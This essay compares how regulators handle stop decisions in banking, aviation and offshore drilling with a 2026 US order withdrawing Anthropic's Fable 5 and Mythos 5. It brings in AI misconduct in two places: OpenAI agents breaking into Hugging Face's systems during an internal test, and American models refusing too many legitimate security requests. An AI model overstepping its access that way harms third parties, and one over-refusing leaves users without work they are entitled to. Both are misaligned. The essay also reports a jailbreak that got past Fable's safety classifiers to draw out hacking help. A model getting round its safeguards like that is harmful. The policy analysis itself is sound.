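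Evidence from Russia is also mixed. *The politics of bank failures in Russia* (Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, 2022) used monthly data on more than 1,400 banks and found fewer failures in the year before presidential elections. If officials were protecting the president, the pattern should have been stronger for banks whose failure would have done more political damage, but it was not.

### The savings and loan crisis

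American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money mainly to people buying homes. Around 1980 rising interest rates left many of them insolvent. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation guaranteed their deposits, so closing a thrift meant finding the money to pay its depositors. Regulators instead relaxed the rules on how much capital a thrift needed, and many insolvent thrifts stayed open.

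The economist Edward Kane called insolvent thrifts that stayed open "zombies". In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (1987), he accused Congress and the thrifts' deposit insurer, the FSLIC, of a "joint policy crime", because Congress would not give the insurer enough staff or money and the insurer would not close the thrifts. The owners of an insolvent thrift had little left to lose, so they had a strong incentive to make risky investments, knowing they would keep any profit and the insurer would cover the losses.

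Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost...*, explain why officials might have preferred to keep thrifts open. The regulators' accounting made thrifts look healthier than they were, so the FSLIC did not have to record the losses it was likely to bear. That protected the reputations and careers of its top officials. Closing a thrift would have forced officials to reveal its losses straight away.

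The Congressional Budget Office estimated that failing to close thrifts promptly had added $66 billion to a $127 billion bailout, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. *Capital forbearance and thrifts* also finds that delay cost significantly more, comparing what it would have cost to deal with 996 weak thrifts at the end of the 1970s with what the government eventually paid or expected to pay. Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, found evidence of damage beyond the insurer, with forbearance feeding a property boom in the 1980s and then a bigger bust.

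Regulators defended forbearance as an efficient way to help weak institutions recover. That hope had some basis, since falling interest rates could have rescued some thrifts. Some officials who looked timid may also have simply lacked the money to close thrifts and pay their depositors. The thrift regulators asked Congress for more funds in 1985, and in 1987 Congress gave them $10.8 billion, less than they had requested.

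California's Lincoln Savings and Loan is the clearest example of direct political pressure. Five US senators who had received $1.3 million in political contributions from its chairman, Charles Keating, intervened with the regulators on its behalf. Examiners in San Francisco then recommended seizing Lincoln in 1987, but the regulators left it open until 1989. Its collapse cost the federal government more than $3 billion. Danny Wall, the head of the thrift regulator, resigned that December after heavy criticism. The Senate's ethics committee found that three of the senators had interfered improperly, and only the other two ran for re-election.

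Such interventions continued after the thrift crisis, even after Congress had passed a law meant to make regulators act sooner. In January 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation tried to seize AmTrust, a thrift in Cleveland, but a local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure. According to Liu and Ngo, it took place 11 months later and cost the insurance fund $2 billion.

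### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground any type of aircraft it considers unsafe, and airlines may keep flying that type until it does. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made an automatic system push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA knew about this system within days. On 7 November it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and Boeing began work on new software. The agency's engineers then estimated that, without a fix, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years, with more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA did not publish this estimate and let the aircraft keep flying.

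The estimate is less damning than it sounds, because it covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400, about a twelfth of that number, were then in service. If every aircraft carried the same risk, one crash every three years for the full fleet meant one every 36 years for the aircraft in service, or about a 1 per cent chance of a crash in five months. That is intolerable by airline standards, but officials who expected Boeing's fix within months, and thought their instructions to pilots would help, could persuade themselves to wait.

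On 10 March 2019, before the software was ready, the same system caused an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX to crash, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. Britain, the European Union and many other countries followed on 12 March, but that evening the FAA said it had no basis to ground the aircraft. President Trump announced a US grounding on 13 March, a few hours after Canada's. By then, satellite data and wreckage had linked the two crashes.

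Boeing had the most to lose from a grounding, and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had telephoned the president on 12 March to say that the aircraft was safe. Flight attendants' unions and senators from both parties wanted it grounded. Engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had also recommended a grounding, according to a 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. A preliminary calculation there implied a 25 per cent chance of another crash within 60 days, but the engineers lacked the flight data to complete it, and it never went through management review.

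Regulators abroad could ground the aircraft more easily because it was a foreign company's product and most of them had relied on the FAA's judgement that it was safe. The FAA had itself approved the aircraft, so a grounding would raise questions about its own work. It also had a defensible reason to wait, since it wanted data connecting the crashes. Nobody died in the three days the FAA waited, and the earlier decision to leave the aircraft flying after the first crash mattered most.

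This time officials had a disaster to point to, but it did not lead them to order a halt. Many people initially suspected Lion Air's maintenance or its pilots, and investigators later found faults in both. A disaster makes it easier to stop a product only if people agree that the product caused it.

Boeing took most of the blame. Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. But a House committee condemned the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told Congress that the result of the agency's decision had not been satisfactory. The aircraft did not return to service in the United States until late 2020.

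### The volcanic ash closures of April 2010

European officials stopped flights in April 2010 before volcanic ash had hurt anyone. The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull had begun throwing ash high into the air on 14 April, and winds carried it towards Europe. Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and block it. In 1982, all four engines on a British Airways jumbo jet failed in an ash cloud over Indonesia, although the pilots restarted them and landed safely.

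International guidance told pilots to avoid ash in any amount. Engine makers had never agreed on a safe concentration, so once forecasters predicted ash over a country, its authorities had no approved way to let airlines fly. National authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace for up to six days. An official who wanted to reopen it would have had to take responsibility for a new limit, and would have been easy to blame if an aircraft had then crashed.

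Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights and lost an estimated $1.7 billion in revenue. The cancellations affected around 10 million passengers, and European law required many of the airlines to pay for stranded customers' hotels and meals. Lufthansa, KLM and British Airways flew test flights over the weekend and reported no damage. The head of the airlines' trade association called the closures a European embarrassment and accused governments of relying on theoretical models.

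On 20 April Britain's Civil Aviation Authority adopted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, after engine makers agreed their engines could tolerate it. British Airways already had about two dozen long-haul flights heading for the country. In May the authority allowed flights at up to 4 milligrams for limited periods, with the manufacturers' agreement.

Airline pressure clearly hastened these changes, but that doesn't make the new limits wrong. Before the closures, nobody had much reason to pay for research into how much ash an engine could tolerate. Once airlines were losing hundreds of millions of dollars a day, manufacturers and regulators found an answer within a week.

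We still can't say whether the original closures prevented a crash. Flights resumed under the new limits without one, which suggests that the old rule was too strict. But in a 2011 paper, Sigurdur Gislason and colleagues analysed ash from the eruption, found that the particles were unusually sharp and abrasive, and concluded that the concerns about aircraft had been well grounded. This support came a year after the airlines had accused officials of overreacting.

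### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

On the day Britain reopened its airspace, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's well leaked oil into the sea for 87 days, and television viewers could watch the leak live on an underwater camera.

US law let the Interior Department suspend offshore drilling that threatened serious harm. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which stopped work at 33 exploratory wells. He wanted time to find out what had gone wrong and whether companies could contain another spill. The head of the agency that regulated drilling had resigned the day before.

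The halt on deepwater drilling hurt rig owners, their suppliers and thousands of workers, mostly in Louisiana. The administration later estimated that it may have temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the region. In a Bloomberg poll taken in July, while oil was still leaking, 73 per cent of Americans said a ban on deepwater drilling was unnecessary.

Hornbeck, a company that ran supply ships for the rigs, challenged the order in court. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked it, finding that the government had not explained why one accident justified stopping every rig. He asked whether all aeroplanes were a danger because one was. The government had also damaged its case with an Interior Department report, which implied that engineers who had reviewed its safety recommendations supported the moratorium. Several of them objected that they had never endorsed it, and the department's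 inspector general later traced the mistake to editing by White House staff.

Salazar issued a new order on 12 July with a longer explanation and lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. By then Senator Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, was blocking Jack Lew's nomination as budget director, which had nothing to do with drilling. She released it in November, after the government had lifted the moratorium and promised to speed up permits. Her tactic resembles the threats in Dal Bó and Di Tella's model, except that she belonged to the president's own party. Despite this trouble, Salazar stayed in office until 2013, and voters re-elected President Obama in 2012.

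### Defaults, visible dangers and earlier harm

The table treats the two 737 MAX decisions separately, because the evidence and the decision both changed after the second crash.

| Case | If officials did nothing | Was the danger visible? | Harm before the decision | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | The reactor ran | No, the corrosion was hidden | Cracks at similar plants, but no injuries | Dropped the order and allowed seven more weeks |
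| Failing banks | The bank stayed open | Partly, but accounts could hide losses | Growing financial losses | Often waited, especially before elections |
| 737 MAX, first crash | Airlines kept flying | Partly, because the cause was disputed | 189 deaths | Warned pilots and waited for new software |
| 737 MAX, second crash | Airlines kept flying | Yes, once data linked the crashes | 346 deaths | Grounded it after three days |
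| Volcanic ash | Aircraft stayed on the ground | Partly, because thin ash is hard to see | Engine failures years earlier, but no deaths | Closed airspace, then set a limit |
| Deepwater drilling | Drilling continued | Yes, on live video | 11 deaths and a huge oil spill | Ordered a halt within six weeks |

The ash case was the only one in which officials stopped an activity before it had killed anyone, and there the existing rule already required them to. Where officials had to intervene to stop an activity, the American regulators imposed an industry-wide stop only after deaths that people could clearly connect to it. This fits the earlier argument that an official who must sign a release is more cautious than one who must sign a halt.

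But the cases differed in more than the default. Officials could expect the airspace closures to be short because the ash would eventually blow away, while nobody knew how long it would take to fix the 737 MAX. Airlines from many countries shared the loss from the closures, whereas grounding the 737 MAX mainly hurt one American manufacturer. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of the default from these other differences.

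The ash closures also suggest that a strict default doesn't last once it becomes expensive. The rule against flying through ash lasted less than a week under heavy losses. A rule requiring permission to release AI models might be just as fragile if a refusal cost a large industry hundreds of millions of dollars a day, particularly if the regulator had no measured safety limit to defend.

Everyone could see the oil spill, but it showed only that one leaking well was dangerous. The government still had to persuade a judge that the other rigs might be dangerous too. An official who stopped all frontier AI development after one company's accident would probably face the same objection. Davis-Besse required the opposite inference, from six cracked reactors to a seventh that nobody had inspected. That inference was sound, but the NRC's staff were reluctant to rely on it.

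A decision about an unreleased AI model would resemble Davis-Besse more than the other four cases. Work continues unless an official intervenes, the developer knows most about the danger, and the evidence consists largely of tests and trouble with similar systems. The NRC had advantages that AI officials lack, including a clear legal power and decades of experience, but only a thin steel lining prevented a serious accident at the plant.

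### Why famous cases cannot show how often officials hold back

These cases became well known because something went wrong or a halt was very expensive. If workers had found sound steel at Davis-Besse, hardly anyone would now remember the order that the NRC dropped. Officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. We know little about the others, and some may have been equally risky but happened to turn out well.

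By the start of November, 10 of the 12 most vulnerable plants had inspected their nozzles, or agreed to do so before the deadline, without an order from the NRC. The NRC let an eleventh, D.C. Cook in Michigan, run for 19 extra days because it had already been shut down for part of the year. The Davis-Besse case, taken alone, therefore understates the regulator's ability to get plants to stop.

A collection of disasters can mislead readers about how often officials use their stop powers. Suppose two agencies each face 1,000 doubtful cases. The strict agency stops 900 and the lenient one stops 100. If 1 per cent of the activities that continue end in disaster, the strict agency has one disaster and the lenient one has nine. A historian who studied only those ten disasters would find that officials at both agencies had held back every time, although the strict agency stopped nine cases out of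 ten.

People remember the ash closures and the drilling moratorium because those halts were costly and controversial. When a regulator quietly stops one unsafe machine for a week, there is little to write about. So although officials held back in most of these cases and ordered a halt in others, the cases don't show how common either choice is.

Hindsight makes matters worse, because investigators at Davis-Besse already knew about the hole in the lid when they read the staff's memos. A warning that seemed minor in 2001 would have stood out to them in 2002. Meserve made this complaint, and it applies to the FAA's crash estimate too.

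The banking studies largely avoid the first problem because they include banks that survived. They show that the timing of official action changed with elections, which a list of scandals could not show. But they do not establish how many banks regulators should have closed. If officials closed too few banks every year, the studies would detect only the extra delay before elections.

To measure how often officials hold back from ordering a halt, researchers would need to select cases by the decision officials faced, not by whether a disaster followed. They could collect every shutdown order an agency's staff drafted over ten years, signed or not, and ask outside experts to judge each one on the evidence available at the time, without telling them what happened afterwards. At the FAA, they could do the same with every aircraft whose estimated risk exceeded the agency's guidelines. Agencies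 would have to keep those drafts and record who had argued for them, which the NRC failed to do at its meeting on 28 November 2001.

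## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 American officials made Anthropic withdraw two frontier models that, as far as the public knows, had not hurt anyone. The officials acted about a day after hearing of a problem. In the cases from other industries where products would also have stayed on sale unless regulators stepped in, American regulators mostly waited for deaths or heavy losses before acting.

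### Trouble before the release

Anthropic and the administration had been quarrelling for months. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that no American business had received that label before. Anthropic went to court. According to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*, the judge, Rita Lin, rejected the idea in March that disagreeing with the government could make a company a potential saboteur, calling it "Orwellian".

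Relations improved in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. These organisations were meant to fix their own systems before criminals had anything similar. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked.

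The additions made officials trust Anthropic less. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks before imposing them. The National Security Agency (NSA) was also pressing for emergency controls before the new models came out, so some officials were considering a halt before anyone reported the flaw that led to one.

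### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

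Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

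*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published by Politico, gives the most detailed account of the next day. On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss Fable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less serious than a jailbreak that switched off all the safeguards. The officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof". They urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. He asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

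Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

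The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Since the company could not tell which of its users were foreign, it had withdrawn both models for everyone by 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of that day. Lutnick telephoned Amodei, at President Trump's direction, to say that the letter was coming. After reading it, Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, officials used a law about foreigners to take the models away from Americans as well.

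### The two accounts of 12 June

Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about much of what happened that Friday. Most of them spoke anonymously, and each side had an interest in blaming the other for the withdrawal. The table combines what they told Politico with reporting from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

| | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
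|---|---|---|
| Before the release | They told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the president's new executive order | The government discussed Fable with the company several times and did not object |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes |
| What officials asked for | They begged the company for hours to work with them | They gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without details of the threat |
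| How Anthropic responded | It brushed the problem off as isolated | It never refused to fix anything |
| What the jailbreak did | It opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model | It found minor flaws that other public models could also find |

Some of these claims are compatible. Officials first asked for Amodei at about noon. If that was Eastern time, roughly four hours passed between his first call and the letter, which is enough time for both a long argument and a 90-minute deadline. Amodei could also have refused to withdraw the model without refusing to repair it.

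Each side also seems to have exaggerated. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, says the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed was behind the order. So Anthropic did get some details, though perhaps not in the first call. But if officials had spent hours explaining the danger, they could have included a sentence about it in the letter.

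The disagreement about the jailbreak matters most because it bears on whether the halt was justified. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from a Chinese developer, found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, a criminal who lost access to Fable could have used another model, so the withdrawal prevented very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, which makes its claim easier to check than the officials' secret evidence.

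The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). That suspicion would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well, although Amazon's report was about Fable.

### How the models came back

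Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, said the changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. In his letter, which Semafor obtained (*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026), he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for these partners, but he did not mention Fable.

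Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), his letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

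Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why Fable had to go offline while Anthropic improved them.

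The order kept the models off the market from 12 June until Lutnick signed a release. Like drug reviewers, officials could now expect blame for anything harmful they approved. They approved the models in 18 days, though the risk of blame might have led them to keep asking for more evidence. The new classifier may have satisfied them, but they were also under pressure from customers and allied governments that wanted the models back.

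### Who objected, and what the order cost

On 14 June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. In an open letter led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, the signatories argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to SC Media, they thought the jailbreak allowed only secure code review, the routine checking of software for weaknesses, and they did not consider this an offensive ability. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that they said the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. The signatories had a professional use for these models and therefore an interest in the outcome, but they were also well qualified to judge the jailbreak.

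Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems the public uses over the internet. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thought the order "facially plausible", because export controls can work as a licensing system. Anthropic complied and negotiated. In its statement on 12 June, it said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

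Anthropic's losses from the order are hard to estimate. Its revenue in the following quarter was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so 19 days without any sales would have cost roughly $3.5 billion. It probably lost far less, because its other models stayed available and customers had used the new ones for only three days. Investors had more reason to worry about the order itself than about the lost sales, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the government had just shown that it could shut off the company's best product in an afternoon.

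Other countries lost access too. Allied governments had been using Anthropic's models to protect their networks, and European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Foreign developers used the order to market models they must have trained well before June. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and advertised its borderless access. A Japanese developer promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare.

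In August a group of senators complained that a "black-box" process for approving models would drive customers to Chinese ones. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the order. Share prices rise for many reasons, so that is weak evidence of harm. The senators had a stronger example of the harm excessive caution can do. A company investigating a break-in by an OpenAI model that summer turned to a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests.

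Many people criticised the order, but the officials behind it do not seem to have suffered much in the short run. Lutnick stood beside the president at the G7 summit days later and then negotiated the models' return. Bessent, who had pressed Amodei to withdraw Fable, was still Treasury secretary in September. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser and normally an opponent of regulation, defended the decision. The Commerce Department's spokesman claimed credit for how quickly the department had resolved the matter.

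President Trump said Amodei had responded "very responsibly". When asked whether Anthropic was a national security threat, Trump said "not now, but a week ago, maybe", according to Quartz (2026).

### Why this halt was easy to order

The order disproves the claim that officials never stop a frontier model. It is much weaker evidence against the view that fear of blame discourages them from doing so, because an official could order this halt at little personal risk.

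Lutnick was carrying out the president's wishes, so he had no reason to fear that the president would dismiss him for the order. Jassy's warning also made it riskier to do nothing. If hackers had used Fable to attack a bank the following week, investigators would have learned that the head of Amazon had told the Treasury secretary about the flaw. If the order proved to be a mistake, Lutnick could reverse it with another letter.

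These differences could matter a great deal to the official in the earlier example, who cares only about blame and orders a halt when the danger is above 25 per cent. Suppose that the president's support and the ease of reversing the order reduce the blame for halting from 10 units to 2. Suppose also that the warning raises the official's chance of receiving the 100 units of blame, if a disaster happens, from 40 to 90 per cent. The official would then order a halt when the danger is above 2/(0.9 × 100), or about 2 per cent.

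Officials are unlikely to be as ready to stop a training run. The order kept two finished products from customers, but Anthropic kept the weights and could go on training their successors. If an official stopped training for a year, the company could not recover that time. An official who stopped every developer also could not count on the industry being divided, as it was in June, when one of Anthropic's own investors had raised the alarm and its main rival, OpenAI, stayed publicly silent about the dispute.

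The case gives more support to critics who think officials stop things too readily. The government acted three days after the release, on a report about one product, without publishing a standard that the product had failed. Anthropic said applying the same test to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Yet a quick temporary withdrawal can be reasonable when officials have alarming evidence and cannot yet judge it, and on 12 June they did not know how the later tests would turn out. The next two weeks are harder to defend, because officials then had time to try the technique on other models.

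### The request to delay GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing a new model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, so he also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

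OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described the arrangement as voluntary but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". After more government testing, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

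Nobody compelled the delay, so it was not strictly a halt. But OpenAI received the request while its main rival's best models were offline, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Fear may not fully explain the delay, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic.

When news came that OpenAI could go ahead, the White House denied having approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This position helps officials avoid blame, because they can say the choice was OpenAI's whether customers resent the delay or the model later does harm. Officials who can deny having stopped anything may ask for delays even when the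 danger is slight, and the public would have trouble finding out how often they do.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI's agents actually broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, during an internal test, whereas in June officials had worried about attacks that somebody might carry out with Fable.

Public accounts of the federal response describe no order to stop any OpenAI model or training run. They also mention no private request like the one officials made over GPT-5.6, though there may have been one. The White House monitored the incident, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. In early August the administration finished a voluntary testing framework that it had been writing since before the break-in, and discussed it privately with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Fortune (2026) pointed out that keeping the framework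 secret would do little to reassure a public that had just learned about the Hugging Face incident.

Legislators wanted the government to do more. A bipartisan Senate letter of 3 August, quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane, cited the break-in as proof that the federal government "cannot be passive". In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill switch bill, and six members proposed a separate bill that would require independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors.

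OpenAI paused some of its training on its own initiative. Four months later, on 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit can make carelessness expensive, but filing one does not stop a model. Suing is also easier for an official than ordering a halt, because a judge decides the case on evidence of harm that has already happened.

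### Why officials treated the companies differently

The most obvious explanation for the order is hostility towards Anthropic. The administration had already tried to exclude the company from defence work, and Sacks had accused it of fear-mongering and employing "leftists". OpenAI's president had donated to a super PAC that supports President Trump. Jassy had warned Bessent about every developer's models, but officials restricted only Anthropic's. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, and some facts support him. Bessent had helped to repair relations with Anthropic that spring, and the government lifted the controls once the company had met its demands. Within two weeks, officials also pressed OpenAI to hold back its best model, which they would probably not have done if they had only wanted to hurt Anthropic.

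Officials say that Anthropic refused a request and OpenAI accepted one, and they told Politico that export controls were "a last resort". This explains why Anthropic received an order while OpenAI only delayed a launch, but it depends on the disputed calls of 12 June. The companies were also in different positions. Amodei had to decide within hours whether to withdraw a product that customers were already using. Altman had more time, only had to postpone a launch, and had already seen what happened to Anthropic.

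Neither explanation fully accounts for the Hugging Face case, where the law may have mattered more. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and officials could present Fable as a danger to national security because foreigners might use it for cyberattacks. But the Hugging Face break-in came from OpenAI's own test in the United States. The Commerce Department could perhaps have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from working with the unreleased model, since its order against Anthropic had covered employees, but that would have been a clumsy way to make a test safer. Still, the law is not a complete excuse, because the agents also ran on other OpenAI models. If any of those were on sale, officials could have restricted them as they had restricted Fable.

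Timing may also have mattered. Fable was still available to anyone who knew the jailbreak, so withdrawing it could prevent future attacks. The Hugging Face break-in was over, and OpenAI had begun to respond, by the time officials were deciding what to do about it. A halt would have been useful only if officials expected a similar incident, and Amodei's warnings in September suggest they had reason to.

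The explanation most favourable to the blame view is that officials had learned from June. The order had drawn an open letter from the country's security experts, complaints from allies and a marketing campaign by Chinese developers, and nobody could point to an attack it had prevented. That experience might well make officials hesitate to order another halt in July. But officials who cared only about the public might hesitate too, because the first halt did a good deal of harm and probably achieved little.

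The White House had also made a second order harder to justify by saying, about a week before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies. An official who wanted to stop an OpenAI model would have had to explain why that was no longer true.

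## Whether rules can change the incentive

An official who wanted to stop an OpenAI model in July 2026 had no published standard to cite and nobody to share the blame with. If the halt had prevented a disaster, probably nobody could have proved it. Legislators could change these conditions, and most proposals for doing so copy methods governments already use for banks, stock markets, drugs or military bases.

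An imagined decision helps to compare possible rules. A developer is halfway through training a model when government testers estimate a 5 per cent chance that it will cause a disaster. An official can stop the training for 60 days. On the invented figures used earlier, society should want a halt when the chance of disaster is above 0.5 per cent. The official would order one only above 25 per cent, because a halt brings 10 units of blame, while a disaster brings a 40 per cent chance of 100 units. Suppose the developer can also do the official 10 units of damage through lawsuits, advertising or lobbying the president. The threshold then rises to 20/40, or 50 per cent. For the official to stop this training, a rule would have to bring the threshold below 5 per cent despite the developer's pressure.

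### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger is a rule set in advance that starts a measure when a stated condition is met. Congress could, for example, stop the training of any model that reaches a certain score on a test of hacking ability, unless the official signs a waiver. The official could then blame the law for the halt, so refusing a waiver might bring only 2 units of blame. An official who signed one would be certain to receive the 100 units if a disaster followed. The official would therefore refuse whenever the chance of disaster was above 2 per cent, and the imagined model would be stopped. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, by contrast, the secretary would still have to choose to act after an incident.

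Politicians like triggers partly because they deflect blame. Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, argued that governments were using more of them because politicians wanted to reduce conflict, bind their successors and avoid blame, and that a wish to save work could not alone explain the increase. He warned that triggers often make policy harmfully rigid and cause political disputes over statistics. Once pensions rise automatically with a price index, for instance, people start to argue about how to calculate the index.

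Stock exchanges have the best-known triggers, called circuit breakers. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, and no official had to defend the halts. It helps that everyone can see the index, that no single company controls it and that the pause is short.

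China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent fall ended it for the day. The market closed early on the first day and again on the fourth, when it was open for less than half an hour. Many observers thought investors had sold faster because they feared being locked in, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. An AI developer close to a limit might also hurry to finish training before the next test.

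### What the bank triggers achieved

Banks offer a longer test of whether triggers stop officials from holding back. In 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, *Bank Supervision*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined 72 cases and found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37. It proposed a "tripwire system". Congress passed a law that year requiring regulators to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the government's insurance fund have to. The table gives the simplest of the original capital tests.

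| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must produce a plan to rebuild its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Tighter limits, for example on executives' bonuses |
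| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

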